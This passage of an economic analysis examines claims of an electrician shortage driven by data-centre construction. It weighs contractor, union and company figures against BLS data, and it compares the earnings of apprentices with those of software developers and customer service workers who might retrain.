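ABC's members pay construction workers' wages, and they would benefit from more recruits, public money for training and looser limits on immigrant labour. Basu warned that failing to find the workers would put "further upward pressure on labor costs", which would be bad for contractors but good for electricians. This interest doesn't make the estimate wrong, but when contractors report a shortage, it may simply mean that workers cost more than they would like to pay.

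These estimates can also change meaning when others cite them. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, wrote that in November 2025 the industry faced "a shortage of roughly 439,000 workers". ABC had used that number for the workers the industry would need to attract over the whole of 2025, and the industry presumably did attract many of them.

People also misuse figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which has no stake in the matter, by treating job openings as new jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes a BLS projection of 81,000 openings a year for electricians through 2034. The BLS has since published a lower figure of about 72,700 a year for 2025–35. It expects the number of electrician jobs to grow by 75,900, or 9%, over that decade, which is about 7,600 a year. The other 65,000 or so openings a year, about 90% of the total, come from the need to replace electricians who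 retire or change occupation.

An opening in this sense is a job that the bureau expects someone to fill, so the number of openings doesn't measure jobs that nobody will take. The figure is useful to people thinking of joining the trade, because retirements create vacancies just as new data centres do. Growth in the number of jobs is a better guide to whether the trade can take in large numbers of workers from other fields, and ten years of projected growth would add fewer jobs than the information sector lost in one year.

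IBEW Local 3, a New York branch of the electricians' union, gives a bleaker account on its website. It says that employment is growing 6% annually, with 73,500 openings a year, and that about 10,000 electricians leave the trade each year while only 7,000 enter. The bureau's 6% was for growth over a decade. At 6% a year, the number of electricians would rise by nearly 80% in ten years, and it couldn't rise at all if more people left than joined. A union also benefits from talk of scarcity, which helps it recruit apprentices and bargain over pay.

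Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the lack of electricians the main thing slowing the company's American data centres. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft was employing electricians who travelled up to 75 miles to work or moved temporarily. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had put back completion dates from 2027 to 2028 partly for lack of labour, which Oracle disputed. Microsoft's use of travelling electricians is hard to explain unless local ones were scarce, though companies do have a reason to blame delays on a labour shortage rather than on their own planning.

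Pay and unemployment figures suggest that the construction labour market is tight but not severely short of workers. Hourly pay in construction rose 4.3% in the year to September 2026, faster than pay across the economy. Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026) gives the industry's unemployment rate as 3.6%, against 4.1% for all industries. If contractors as a whole were short of several hundred thousand workers, pay would probably be rising much faster.

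The shortage is probably real for some trades in some places. Workers on data-centre projects earned about $39 an hour early in 2026, roughly 32% more than those on other sites, according to figures from the hiring platform Skillit reported in Fortune (2026). Skillit makes its money by finding workers for contractors, and its users may not be typical. Part of the premium may reflect longer journeys and more experienced crews. Still, employers don't usually pay a premium this large for workers who are easy to find.

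### New jobs or workers taken from housebuilding

Training an electrician takes more than a few months, so when a data centre needs several hundred at once, most of the labour has to come from other employers, from further away or from existing electricians working longer hours.

Scotty Wristen, an electrician who wires houses in Abilene, Texas, told the Texas Tribune that a large data centre had drained the local pool of electricians and that he now trained anybody he could get. In Louisiana, the union local that covers Meta's site had 500 members, nearly all of whom already had work if they wanted it. House builders in such places lose workers but also take on apprentices they would not otherwise have considered, so data centres indirectly create openings for beginners.

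Nationally, data centres do not appear to have taken large numbers of workers from housebuilders. Residential spending fell 8.8% in the year to September 2026, while residential builders cut only about 1.2% of their jobs. Housebuilders therefore had more workers per dollar of work than a year earlier, whereas losing many staff to data centres should have left them with fewer. Weak demand better explains the slump, given high mortgage rates and a glut of new flats. Residential builders were already losing an average of 3,600 jobs a month in late 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2025).

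A slump in housing can leave framers, roofers and painters short of work even while data-centre builders are hiring, because data centres mostly need electricians and pipefitters. Construction Business Owner quotes Basu attributing the growth in nonresidential trade contractors in late 2025 at least partly to demand for electricians. Like a laid-off information worker, a laid-off roofer would have to retrain for one of those jobs, though he already knows how a building site works.

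Other projects seem to be losing out as well. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors, said that projects outside data centres and power were "being held back" (Obando 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). Competition for labour may be one reason, but interest rates, tariffs and the cost of copper and diesel affect those projects too. KPMG calculates that nonresidential construction would be shrinking without data centres and the power stations and lines that supply them.

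### What a move from desk to trade involves

An electrical apprenticeship usually takes four or five years of paid work under a qualified electrician, along with classes. Most states then require a licence, and apprenticeship hours count towards it. States don't always recognise each other's licences. Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer theirs, but this doesn't shorten the training for new electricians.

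Apprentices commonly start on about half of a qualified electrician's pay and get regular rises. The table assumes 50% in the first year, rising by ten points a year to 90% in the fifth. Both median pay figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the electrician's for May 2025 and the developer's for May 2024.

| Work | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Apprentice, first year | about $32,000 |
| Apprentice, average over five years | about $44,000 |
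| Qualified electrician, median | $63,190 |
| Worker on a data-centre site (Skillit) | about $81,800 |
| Software developer, median | about $133,000 |

The data-centre figure may not match what workers actually earn in a year, because it is exactly the pay for 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year, at $39.33 an hour. Building workers often have gaps between projects, while some earn more through overtime. Paoli (2025), in *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more*, reports that some data-centre workers have earned six-figure pay.

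For a mid-career developer, retraining in a trade pays poorly compared with finding another job, even at lower pay. Over ten years at today's wages, someone who completed a five-year apprenticeship and then worked on data-centre sites for five years with the full 32% premium would earn about $640,000. A developer who found a new job at 80% of their old pay would earn that much in six years. The developer could therefore search for up to four years and still do as well, provided the search succeeded, but few people have the savings to search that long or would take the risk. Retraining looks better to someone who thinks developer jobs are disappearing for good.

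Retraining as an electrician also looks better to people who earned less before. A customer service representative on about $43,000 would lose almost no income during the apprenticeship and earn nearly 50% more afterwards, even on ordinary construction sites. But most clerical and customer service workers are women, while only a few percent of electricians are. That barrier has little to do with training or pay, and a data-centre boom won't remove it by itself.

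Someone who starts an apprenticeship at 45 qualifies at about 50 and then has perhaps 15 years on full pay. The work involves lifting, ladders and cramped spaces, often with evening and weekend shifts. Apprenticeships are open to older people, but a contractor may prefer a beginner who is 20.

Film and software workers may not live near the new data-centre projects. ConstructConnect's *Data Center Report* lists $10.4 billion of new projects in North Carolina in 2026 and $9.9 billion in Texas, with Indiana, Illinois and Michigan also among the leading states. Film work is concentrated in California and New York, and software jobs cluster in a few large cities. A data centre also does not guarantee a strong local construction market. Georgia had several billion dollars of new data-centre projects, but metropolitan Atlanta lost more construction jobs over the year than any other area, while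 Houston gained the most, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026).

### Short courses and the people who apply

To shorten the route into the trade, Meta (2026) announced a free four-week programme for fibre technicians, run by the property services company CBRE. It drew 35,000 applications in its first seven days, according to Entrepreneur. Meta hopes to train thousands of people over several years. If that means 5,000 places, the programme received seven applications for each in its first week.

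A larger scheme followed in June 2026. Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026) describes America's Workforce Academy, which offers free training in trades including welding, plumbing and electrical work and promises a job at the end. It began in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that the course takes five weeks, that applicants need no experience, and that Meta pays for tuition and housing and provides a daily stipend. ABC is one of the partners.

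Five weeks of training is enough to start as a helper or a fibre installer, but a graduate who wants an electrical licence would still need an apprenticeship with years of supervised work. The fibre graduates go to contractors working on Meta's own sites, so their jobs depend on how long Meta keeps building. Meta also has an interest in enlarging the pool of data-centre construction workers, which should hold down its labour costs.

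Google pledged $15 million for training in 2025, and Oracle says it intends to invest in local programmes. Neither announcement shows how many people will finish a course or where they came from.

The 35,000 applications to Meta's academy show that many Americans want this kind of work if someone else pays for the training, but not how many of the applicants had worked in offices. The academy is open to new graduates and career changers, and a warehouse worker has as much reason to apply as a laid-off editor. Meta cut 8,000 white-collar jobs in the same year, but there is no evidence that those workers applied.

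The claim that technology workers are moving into the trades comes from recruiters. Randstad, a staffing company that earns fees from filling such jobs, analysed more than 50 million job adverts and found that demand for robotics technicians had more than doubled since late 2022, while demand had risen 67% for heating and cooling engineers and 30% for construction roles. Job adverts do not record who was hired.

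There seems to be no published count of workers who have moved from information jobs into construction. The government's displaced-worker survey probably included fewer than a hundred people from the information sector. If one in twenty had gone into construction, that would be four or five people, too few for a reliable estimate of the rate. State tax records would be a better source because they could show the same worker moving from a software company to an electrical contractor.

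Union membership gives a hint of how many people from all backgrounds are entering electrical work. The IBEW local for Washington and its suburbs in Maryland and Virginia, where data centres are unusually dense, has doubled since 2018 to 14,700 members, according to ITIF. It has gained about 1,000 members a year in one of the best places in the country for this work, and some of them will have already been electricians at non-union firms.

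### Is there a blue-collar boom?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called AI "the largest infrastructure build-out in human history" and expects it to create many jobs for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. Nvidia sells the chips that go into data centres, but some evidence supports his view. Construction employment grew by 1.1% in the year to November, about twice as fast as employment overall. Manufacturing has been adding jobs again, helped by orders for AI equipment. An analysis by the Burning Glass Institute found that the unemployment gap between people with and without a college education had narrowed, and the unemployment rate for those without one is lower than it has been in decades.

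Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?*, objects that people without any college education still do worse than college graduates. Their unemployment rate is about 4.7%, against 2.7% for graduates, and more than a third of the new jobs in a recent monthly report were in low-wage sectors such as food service. This is a fair objection to the idea that workers without college education now have the advantage. It does less to weaken the claim that electricians are doing well, since they are a small part of the non-college workforce and earn much more than most of it.

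The boom is also narrow. Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* reports that private nonresidential spending fell by more than 7% between April 2025 and June 2026 despite the data centres. Construction now depends on one kind of customer, and a handful of companies could end much of the growth by changing their investment plans.

That is a bigger problem for a newcomer than for someone already qualified. A developer who starts an apprenticeship in early 2027 will finish in 2031 or 2032, years after the projects that now have approval. The data-centre premium may have gone by then, but the vacancies left by retiring electricians will probably remain, so they are the safer reason to join the trade.
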